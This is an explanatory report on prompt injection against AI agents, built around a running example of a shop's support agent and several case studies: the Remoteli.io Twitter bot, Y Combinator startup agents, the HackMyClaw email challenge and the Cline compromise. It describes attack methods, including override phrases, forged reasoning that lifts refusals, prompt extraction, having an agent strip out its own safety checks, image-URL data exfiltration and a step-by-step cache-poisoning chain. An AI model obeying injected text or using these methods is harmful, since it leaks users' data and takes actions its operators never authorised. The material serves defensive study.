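# Expecting prompt injection in production AI agents: why builders assume attack and how they plan for it

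## What prompt injection is and where an agent meets it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The attacker puts instructions in text that the software should treat as data, such as an email or a product review, and the model follows them. The name dates from September 2022, when the target was typically a chatbot or a translation tool and the result was typically a silly reply. Attacks can now do more harm because developers have since connected models to tools that send email, run code and move money.

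### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading inputs and calling tools that act on other systems. Developers long used the word loosely. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from other people before he defined an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025).

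A three-person online shop might have a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, opens the links customers send and issues refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and includes a link to some photographs. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, assembles one long text. The text begins with the operator's instructions, which say what the shop sells, when it gives refunds and what each tool available to the model does. The request that starts the job comes next, in this case a standing instruction from the shop's owners to deal with every new message, followed by the email itself. Some agents also search a store of documents at this point and add any matching passages.

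The model only produces text, so it cannot look up an order by itself. When its text has the form of a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to pass to it), the harness carries out the call. The model proposes an order lookup, and the harness queries the shop's database and adds the order record to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. This time it proposes opening the link, and the harness fetches the page and adds its text too. On the third pass the model proposes a refund of £30, and the harness sends the request to the payment service and adds the confirmation. On the fourth, the model writes a reply to the customer and the loop stops.

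By then the text includes sentences from the shop's owners, the customer and whoever wrote the linked page. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the same cycle into six steps and place the weakness in this shared text. A conventional program has separate inputs for different kinds of data, whereas an agent keeps everything in a single context with only textual markers between the parts. They rate the developer's and user's prompts as trusted, retrieved documents as partly trusted and tool results as untrusted, but nothing in the context enforces those ratings.

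### The translation example and the comparison with SQL

The flaw became widely known before most people had heard of agents. In September 2022 the data researcher Riley Goodside told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must keep translating regardless, but GPT-3 output the taunt again.

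Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Researchers at the startup Preamble had published the flaw a few days earlier, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and within the week strangers were using it to steer a company's public Twitter bot. Willison was worried that developers building products on GPT-3 wrote an instruction, appended the user's words and sent the result as one string. Willison found that the same attack could expose a translation prompt's hidden instructions.

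Programmers had seen this problem before in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless website builds its query by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed in the username box. If the visitor types a character that ends the name early and follows it with a command, the database runs the command, which can delete a whole table. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes a template with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately. The database takes the query's structure from the template alone and treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to compare with other names. This works even if nobody recognises the attack, because a username containing commands is handled like any other username and matches no one.

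Willison hoped language models could offer the same separation, with one slot in each call for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already had both slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought the separation would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to achieve with the way models were designed at the time.

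The slots exist only outside the model. Everything that comes in through them becomes one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. A parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, which English lacks. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper's history of injection flaws lists the remedy for prompt injection as "(open)".

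Developers have since come closer to Willison's two slots. *SecPO* (2026) describes a chat format with a separate message role for untrusted data, and assumes that an attacker's text cannot break out of it. But the model respects the role only to the extent that it has been trained to, and text inside the role can still imitate a trusted message. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful, but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture, or establish how rare successful attacks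 can become in the current one.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection may expect the same kind of fix. David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Both descriptions seem fair. The SQL comparison is right about the cause, and it misleads only builders who look for an equivalent of the parameterised query.

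### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside typed the attack himself, which makes it direct injection, where the injected text comes from the person using the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named a second kind, indirect injection, where the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads for someone else, who becomes the victim. The paper showed that attackers can reach systems this way even if they have no access to them. One of its targets was Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in a user's browser, including text hidden from the user.

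The shop's owners are the users of their agent, so an instruction hidden in a customer's email is an indirect injection. If the owners had put a chat window on their website, a customer typing the same instruction there would be the user, and the injection would be direct. Greshake and colleagues also describe a case in between, in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat without noticing the instruction hidden in it. Sources also define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes it as coming from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, includes any injected text that overrides a trusted instruction, even a user's text that overrides the operator's. Two counts of "prompt injection" may therefore cover different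 kinds of attack.

A support agent also has to follow some of the instructions it finds in data, a case that *SecPO* excludes from its definition. The shop's agent meets this case in many emails, because customers ask for refunds by email. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress the content these tasks need. The shop has to decide which requests customers may make and treat any others as untrusted, because an agent that ignored every request in an email would also ignore legitimate ones.

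### Where untrusted content comes in

Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written. Email is the plainest channel, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison (2026) describes a case in which the mail assistant Superhuman AI was summarising an inbox when one hostile message made it send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's web form. Tickets are another such channel. At Cline, which makes a coding tool, the title of a bug report made the agent that sorted such reports run commands. A coding agent from the data company Snowflake followed instructions at the bottom of a README file in a code repository that a user had asked it to review. A researcher built a web page that got Anthropic's Claude to spell out the user's name and employer by following a chain of links, one letter at a time.

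Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Many agents get their tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and the supplier's description of each tool goes into the agent's context. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, warns that a supplier can change the description after the user has approved the tool. *SoK* places tool definitions at the same level of trust as the developer's prompt, but makes an exception for MCP descriptions.

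Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injection can be copied into an agent's stored memory and so survive into later sessions. If the shop's agent saves a note about a customer today, it will read that note next month along with its own records, even if an attacker supplied the wording.

Text that looks internal can also come from outside. The shop keeps its order records in its own database, but the customer typed the name and delivery note in each one. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of indirect injections, notes that an attacker who poisons a trusted source may bypass restrictions that apply only to untrusted ones. It also describes attackers who split an instruction across several inputs for the agent to combine as it works.

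The text doesn't have to be hostile. In 2024, a chatbot built on the documentation for Willison's software answered a question about the meaning of life as a witty gerbil, because its search had retrieved a release note containing a sample prompt about a gerbil.

### Attacks that resemble it

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, which is an attack on a model's safety training. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method, which requires a trusted instruction to override. If someone opens a plain chat with the model the shop uses, with none of the shop's instructions loaded, and gets a recipe for napalm by telling a story about a grandmother, that is a jailbreak. An email that makes the shop's agent recommend a competitor's kettle is an injection, and a filter for dangerous content would not flag it. Willison likewise points out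 that a detection product trained on jailbreaks may let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how the two attacks can work together, with injection bringing the attacker's text into the context and a jailbreak then loosening the limits on what the model will do.

An attacker can sometimes succeed simply by asking for something the agent should not be able to do. At the end of May 2026, strangers briefly defaced several Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Meta's AI support assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of its normal password reset. Willison (2026) thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, which seems right from the published reports, since the attackers had no rule to override. The same could happen at the shop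 if a customer politely requested a refund on somebody else's order, quoting the order number, and the refund tool never checked who placed the order. Even a model immune to every injection would issue the refund, so the fix is to add that check to the tool.

An attacker can also plant hostile files without giving the model any instructions. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an archive containing a file that ran in place of a standard software component. Willison (2026) first discussed this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had not followed any malicious instruction from the website, and called it a "confused environment attack". For example, a customer could send the shop an archive of receipts in which one file, once the agent unpacks it, replaces part of the program that reads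 receipts. A scan of the archive for hidden instructions would find none. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave agents exposed to hostile data, for example through the values they pass to tools.

### Attempt, success and harm

Reports of prompt injection often conflate attempts, successes, and harm. An attempt occurs when an injection reaches the agent, a success when the agent follows it, and harm when someone loses something as a result.

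Suppose the shop's agent receives an email with instructions to refund £900 on a £30 kettle. This counts as an attempted injection once the harness adds the email to the context. The attempt succeeds if the model proposes the £900 refund, even if the refund tool then rejects it for exceeding the order price and the shop loses nothing. If the tool pays the refund, the injection also causes harm.

Published figures usually measure only one of these events. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a stated test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. It doesn't measure how many attempts a real service will face or how much damage a successful one would do. Definitions also vary. *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts injection as achieved once the attacker's instructions are in the context, which this report counts as only an attempt.

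A public challenge in 2026 shows that prompt injection attempts can do harm even when they fail. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to extract secrets by email from a test assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training has made such attacks much harder, though not as a guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Processing the emails still cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage, and the volume of mail led Google to suspend the account.

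## The argument for assuming that attacks will come

None of the 6,000 or so emails in Irarrázaval's challenge got a secret out of the assistant, and a builder could reasonably take that as a reason to relax. Security advice for agents nevertheless starts from the assumption that someone will attack and may get through. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Models cannot reliably tell whose text they are reading.
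2. Anyone who can write to one of an agent's inputs can try an injection, at little cost.
3. Some people have a motive to try, if only curiosity.
4. An attacker who fails can try again.
5. An agent's actions can cause loss.

People draw three conclusions from these premises and often treat them as one. The most modest is that the builder of a public agent should expect attempts. A stronger one is that some attempts will succeed. The strongest is that the builder should design the service as if an attacker already controlled the model.

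### Whether models can tell whose text they are reading

Chat formats mark each stretch of text with a tag for its role, such as the operator's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning has its own tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model identifies the role of a text by its tag or by how the text sounds.

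Ye and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that estimates which role the model has assigned to each token from the numbers the model computes internally for it. They trained the probe on ordinary web text, wrapping identical passages in each of five role tags, so that it could learn only what the tags do to the model's internal state. Real chats would not have worked as training data, because a user's text both has the user tag and sounds like a user.

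They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. They also took user messages from 200 real conversations and tagged them as tool output, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. Across four open models, the probes still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

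To see whether this matters for attacks, Ye and colleagues added a forged paragraph to harmful requests that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the 313 requests and at most 4% of standard jailbreaks. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time, and the other three more than 80%. The argument in the forgery hardly mattered, since forgeries that gave an absurd reason for permission, such as the user's clothing, worked about as often as those that gave a plausible one. But when another model rewrote each forgery to keep the argument and remove the phrasing typical of a model's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing just the phrase "The user" lowered the success rate from 61% to 42%.

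The fall from 61% to 10% covers only jailbreaks typed into a chat by someone who wants forbidden content. Commands hidden in web pages are closer to what the shop's agent faces, and Ye and colleagues tested those separately, on an agent that had to summarise a page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on every other model. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In a further 1,000 attempts, they kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, for instance by stating that the user had written it. The command succeeded in 2% of the attempts in the group that the probe scored as least like user text, and in 70% of those in the group scored as most like user text.

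Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly because they have memorised what known attacks look like, which helps little against new ones. This is good evidence that models can't reliably keep the roles apart, but it doesn't show that no model ever could. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the six OpenAI models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot forged reasoning. The 2% figure shows that a model can resist a familiar attack quite well while the underlying weakness remains.

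### Cost, motive and repetition

Anyone with an email account can try an injection on the shop's agent for free, and the rest of an attack can be cheap too. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes researchers who needed somewhere to send stolen data without setting off an alarm. For about five dollars, they registered an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses.

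AI is also making attacks cheaper in general. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine automated hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC found that these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from each failure and cost little to run at scale. Its account concerns ordinary weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, rather than prompt injection, so it supports the premise only indirectly. But software that already tries every form on a website could put an injection in each one at almost no extra cost.

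A cheap attempt isn't the same as a cheap success, as the participants in Irarrázaval's challenge found.

Strangers were steering a company's Twitter bot within days of the flaw becoming known in 2022, though they had little obvious to gain from it. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, and some of the shop's customers already claim refunds for kettles that arrived intact. The assumption that attacks will come is weakest for an agent with few users and nothing worth stealing. Even that agent can be attacked by someone who has never heard of its owner, because an instruction planted on a web page can reach any agent that opens the page.

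OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows most clearly what repetition can do. Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. OpenAI rewarded it for successes during training, so it also improved from one attack to the next. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and some of its injections steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

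An outsider has a harder time than OpenAI's attacking model, which was given the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to users, and someone writing to the shop sees a reply at most. David C, who wrote the NCSC's December 2025 guidance, also points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may expose them early. The shop can't count on this, because an attacker who guesses which model it uses can practise on a separate account and send only the version that works.

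### What an obeyed instruction can cost

In one demonstration, OpenAI's attacking model put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says a hijacked browser agent might also send money, forward private email or delete files.

David C puts the possible damage at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This estimate is useful, but a list of tools can miss some routes. *Building secure AI agents*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes one. An attacker placed an instruction in a file that GitLab's assistant, Duo, later read. Duo's answer then included an image whose web address the attacker had chosen, and the user's browser contacted that address when it displayed the answer. Private data written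 into such an address is sent with the request, even if the model has no tool for sending anything.

The builder also cannot cap the loss by putting a limit in the agent's instructions. Google explains in its advice to developers on building "zero-trust" agents that an instruction telling a refund agent never to refund more than the order total is only a soft constraint, which an injection can override.

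The builder has more control over this premise than over the other four. A program that summarises public reviews for the person who asked, with no tools and no private data, can do little harm beyond giving a bad summary. The shop's agent could do more because it can issue refunds and look up customers' addresses.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

Builders can expect prompt injection attempts against any agent that strangers can reach, simply because attempts take little effort and some people have a motive to make them. This would be true even if the model resisted every attack, just as a mail server with an excellent filter still receives spam.

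Some attacks can also be expected to succeed, because models are unreliable and attackers can try again. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, with targets that included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. The teams chose which products to search for flaws, so their results show that attacks on well-funded products can work, but not how often one would work on the shop. Across all the agents in use, some successes are almost certain. A single small service might run for years without one, but its owners would still do better to plan as if an attempt may succeed.

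Developers can apply the design rule without predicting whether an attack will succeed. Vercel tells them to "assume total compromise", to consider the worst that a model that fully obeyed an attacker could do, and to remove any capability whose misuse they couldn't accept. At the shop, such a model could refund any order the refund tool accepts and send any customer's address to a stranger. The owners can work this out in an afternoon, but they have no comparable way to work out how likely an attack is to succeed, because that depends on the model, the attacker and the wording of future emails.

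The rule makes sense because of that difference. A check that stops the refund tool paying more than the order price takes the same work to write whether one injection in ten succeeds or one in a hundred thousand, and it works in either case. The rule depends on the premise about loss, though. If obeying an injected instruction could cause very little loss, even a totally compromised agent needs few extra limits.

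### Official and company positions on a complete fix

The official bodies and companies that have taken a position mostly agree that no complete fix is in sight. They differ in how much they expect better models to help.

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Detecting attacks, marking data as data and training models to prioritise instructions are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that language models don't have. David C recommends using such techniques to make attacks harder, but distrusting any seller who promises to "stop" them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model. David C also notes that SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites used SQL and few were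 protected. He fears a similar wave of breaches as developers add language models to most applications.

The security organisation OWASP, known for its lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications. Its researcher Ariel Fogel still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

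OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering, the manipulation of people into acting against their own interests. It still hopes that users will one day trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. At least one difference matters to builders. A trick that fools one person may not fool the next, but thousands of services run identical copies of the same model, so a message that works on one service's agent has a fair chance of working on another's.

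The comparison is more helpful as a guide to design, which is how OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses it. A company that lets support staff issue refunds expects some customers to mislead them, so its systems limit how much each customer can get back. OpenAI advises builders to give an agent the same controls that a human in its job would work under. It wants the system to limit the impact "even if some attacks succeed". It also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though not every application could afford one.

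Google takes a similar position. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection isn't a problem one can solve once and leave behind. Google's teams collect new attacks, generate variants of them and retrain their defences on the results. Gavish reports that this has made Gemini, Google's model, much better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no success rate from before or after.

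Vercel relies least on the model to resist attacks. It calls containment the only reliable defence, and its advice would be the same for a model that resisted nearly every attack. OpenAI and Google sell agents, so their admissions that prompt injection will persist deserve more weight than their optimism about progress.

### Objections

The five premises establish that an attack is possible, but a critic can fairly reply that many possible things never happen, and that shops don't plan for every possible crime. Only counts of real attempts could show how many injections a small service will receive. The objection is strongest against treating a successful attack on a particular agent as inevitable, and weaker against limiting what the refund tool can do. That precaution makes sense without an estimate of how often attacks occur, just as a shop locks its till without first working out the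 local burglary rate.

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. According to OpenAI, attackers could once hijack a model by adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article, but newer models are less vulnerable to this. Most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But attackers have changed their methods in response. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that looked like a routine message about a company reorganisation and stated that the reader's assistant was authorised to pass on an employee's details. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one user request. OpenAI says filters placed in front of an agent usually miss attacks like this, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie.

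More training doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Better models give the shop good reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but they don't affect how many people will try, and they don't help the owners predict which unfamiliar wording will work.

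The worry that all this caution makes agents useless is justified if the caution is trained into the model. Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to suspect every request to upload a file must also suspect the user's own requests, and then the model's judgement replaces the user's authority. The shop would have the same trouble with an agent that distrusted every email asking for a refund. Some of the precautions that OpenAI recommends to Atlas users, such as keeping the agent logged out of websites and checking each confirmation request, also make the agent less convenient.

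Limits on tools interfere less with the agent's work. If a refund tool can pay no more than the order price, the agent can still believe most customers and settle most complaints alone, though a person must approve any goodwill payment above that amount. Vercel's rule bans only tools whose misuse the owners couldn't accept, and an occasional undeserved £30 refund may be acceptable. For some jobs, no such limit exists. An agent that must read strangers' messages and also move large sums without approval is the kind of case in which David C would consider doing without a language model.

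### The missing disaster and the normalisation of deviance

Security researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022, but so far it has done much less harm than they warned it would. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post about an essay of the same name, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm.

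Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, suggests why a quiet period might mislead people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety rules. Her best-known case is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a seal in one of its boosters. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but those flights had landed safely, so NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

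Rehberger sees AI companies following the same pattern. A language model is an unreliable component, but developers let it take actions with consequences, and usually nothing goes wrong. The essay argues that companies then mistake the absence of successful attacks for robust security. Under pressure from competitors, they skip precautions that would protect them in an attack, such as isolating the agent, restricting its permissions and having a person check its work.

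Recent history somewhat supports the idea that a period with few attacks is weak evidence of safety. SQL injection took more than a decade to reach its peak. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise. Neither case involves prompt injection, but in both, attackers took some time to exploit a known weakness at scale.

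Rehberger's argument doesn't adequately answer the objection, though, because it explains how people could become overconfident without showing that they have. If prompt injection were a minor risk that ordinary precautions kept in check, there would also be few disasters on record, and builders would also be growing more relaxed. Someone who treats every year without a disaster as a sign of complacency has no way of discovering that the danger was small. The argument also doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is or how much a builder should spend to prevent one.

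The comparison with Challenger has another weakness. NASA had damaged seals to examine and discounted them, but a builder who has seen no attack has no such evidence to discount. The argument therefore applies best to builders who have watched their own agent follow a stranger's instructions. Suppose the shop's agent once follows an instruction hidden in an email, but the refund tool rejects the payment. The owners would be making NASA's mistake if they later removed the tool's limit because they had never lost any money. If their logs instead contained hundreds of varied attempts, and the agent had followed none of them, they would have some grounds for confidence in the model.

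## How small and new products come under attack

A builder whose agent has never been attacked can still learn from builders whose products have been. Four cases are documented in detail: a startup's Twitter bot in 2022, a group of new companies' agents in 2025, and, in early 2026, one programmer's email assistant and the agent that sorted bug reports for the coding tool Cline.

### The Remoteli.io bot

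Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, had a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3 and replied to any tweet mentioning remote work. Willison dates its release to 15 September 2022, three days after he coined the term "prompt injection" in a post, and strangers were hijacking the bot the day it was released.

People needed no special access or programming skill to attack the bot. A tweet containing the words "remote work" made it reply, and a sentence telling it to disregard its instructions was usually enough to override them. The Decoder reported that people made it threaten other users, draw pictures out of text characters, accept full responsibility for the Challenger disaster and call members of Congress serial killers. When someone asked for a threat against the president, the bot answered, "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". It was still following its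 original instructions to be positive about remote work and speak as "we", which people had also extracted.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* lists one person as harmed, Stephan de Vries. The bot held no private data and could only tweet, so the damage was to the reputation of the site whose name was on the tweets. Some of the tweets also broke Twitter's rules, which put the account at risk of a ban.

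The builder had few good remedies. The Decoder mentions rules that search incoming text for dangerous patterns, but Willison thought a developer would have to recheck any such defence each time the model changed. The bot could hardly stop reading what strangers wrote, because its whole purpose was to answer them in public. Each successful attack was also a public tweet, so anyone who saw it could copy the wording and try a variation.

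### Sixteen agents from one startup batch

By 2025, a startup's agent could often reach a database or run code. That April, Brandel (2025) tried to break into all 16 publicly accessible agents from the spring batch of Y Combinator, an investor that funds young companies in groups. Brandel broke into seven, each in under 30 minutes, and described three of them in *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*.

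The first company's agent disclosed its hidden instructions when Brandel presented it with an ethical dilemma. It also listed its tools and the values each one accepted. One tool fetched a user's messages and accepted any user ID. The product displayed user IDs in the browser's address bar, which was visible in a demonstration video the company had published. Brandel used the ID from the video to obtain that user's name, email address, documents and messages. The tool relied on the model to request only the logged-in user's data. Brandel recommends that each tool call include the logged-in user's identity so that the server can refuse requests for anyone else's records.

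The second agent ran on a small model with eight billion parameters, and its instructions listed things it must not do. Brandel treated the list as things to try and learned from it that the agent could write and run code. With a little probing, Brandel also found the server's main program, which contained the checks that blocked dangerous operations. Since the agent had permission to write files, Brandel asked it to rewrite the program without the checks, and could then run any code with administrator rights. The company had kept the agent's code and the controls on that code in the same place. Running the code on a separate, disposable machine would have kept them apart.

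The third agent had a tool that created databases from a template at any web address. An attacker could supply a template with a hidden rule that copied each new user's details into a table only the attacker could read.

Brandel told the founders about the flaws, says they have all been fixed, and does not name the companies. There is no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws first. Direct injection was the entry point in each case, but a tool that did too much for whoever asked caused the serious damage.

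Brandel's company, Casco, sells security testing, and the article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Because the startups are anonymous, outsiders can't check the findings. The article does give the number of agents Brandel tried, which many such reports omit, but 16 is a small number. If they had been a random sample of new startups' agents, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

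### HackMyClaw

Irarrázaval's email challenge shows how publicity affects the email an agent receives. The assistant, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. It read incoming email and had access to a file of secrets. Its defence was about 15 lines of instructions telling it never to reveal the file and never to run code in response to an emailed request. On 17 February, hentrep (2026) posted the challenge on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

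Three days later, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. When Willison (2026) wrote about the challenge in June, the totals were 6,000 attempts and 2,000 people. About two-thirds of the emails and four-fifths of the senders therefore probably arrived in the first three days. These fractions are rough because the early count includes every email, and some people had written to congratulate Fiu on reaching the top of Hacker News.

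The attackers were contestants competing for a sponsored bounty. They posed as an OpenClaw administrator, an auditor with a 24-hour deadline, and Fiu's future self. One sent 20 variations in four minutes. Several tried French, Spanish or Italian, perhaps hoping that the model's safety training was weaker in those languages.

The attacks all failed, but they were still a nuisance for Irarrázaval. The flood of mail and the agent's rapid requests set off Google's fraud detection, and it took three days to get the suspended account back. Model usage eventually cost $500, of which $200 had been spent by 20 February, mostly on reading emails rather than answering them. The agent also got worse at its job. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails because they looked like more attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. If the shop's agent did that, even failed attacks would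 leave customers with broken kettles without an answer.

The contest was a weaker test of the agent than a determined attack would have been. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise, so later contestants faced an agent that already had this warning. Most of them sent one message and got no reply to learn from. Irarrázaval considers someone who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than someone who sends 20 versions of a message at once, and he suspects that a weaker model would have failed.

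### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant from a startup of the same name. Its editor extension was widely used, with more than five million installs by early 2026, but an attacker got in through a new agent. The maintainers had set up this agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, on 21 December 2025 to respond to bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. GitHub calls these reports issues, and anyone with an account can open one. The software running the agent copied each issue's title straight into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run any command on its machine.

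The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how a single issue could lead to a hostile release of Cline:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper program. Installing it runs the attacker's code automatically, before the model can inspect it.
2. The code now runs on the agent's machine, which holds no publishing credentials. But GitHub lets all the jobs on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of files that saves them from fetching the same components every time.
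3. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the code puts altered files in their place under the expected names.
4. That night, the job that builds Cline's daily test version loads the altered files. They run inside a job that does have publishing credentials, and send those to the attacker.
5. The credentials for the test version also work for the main one, so the attacker can publish an update to Cline's ordinary users.

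Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and the agent followed the injected instructions every time. According to a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan did not run overt tests on Cline's own repository.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, through GitHub's private channel and by email. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, once by writing to the chief executive, but received only a ticket number that appeared to be automated. On 9 February, Khan published the details, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

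Eight days later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attack had begun before Khan's article appeared. A public archive of GitHub activity still held a deleted issue from 28 January, 38 days after the agent went live and 12 days before the article. The issue's author used the name "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the "i" in "github". The title closely followed wording from Khan's test copy, which had been public since the start of January. Five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed the title to "user error".

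Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and released. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the credentials.

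Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked didn't display that token, so it showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, the program behind HackMyClaw. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

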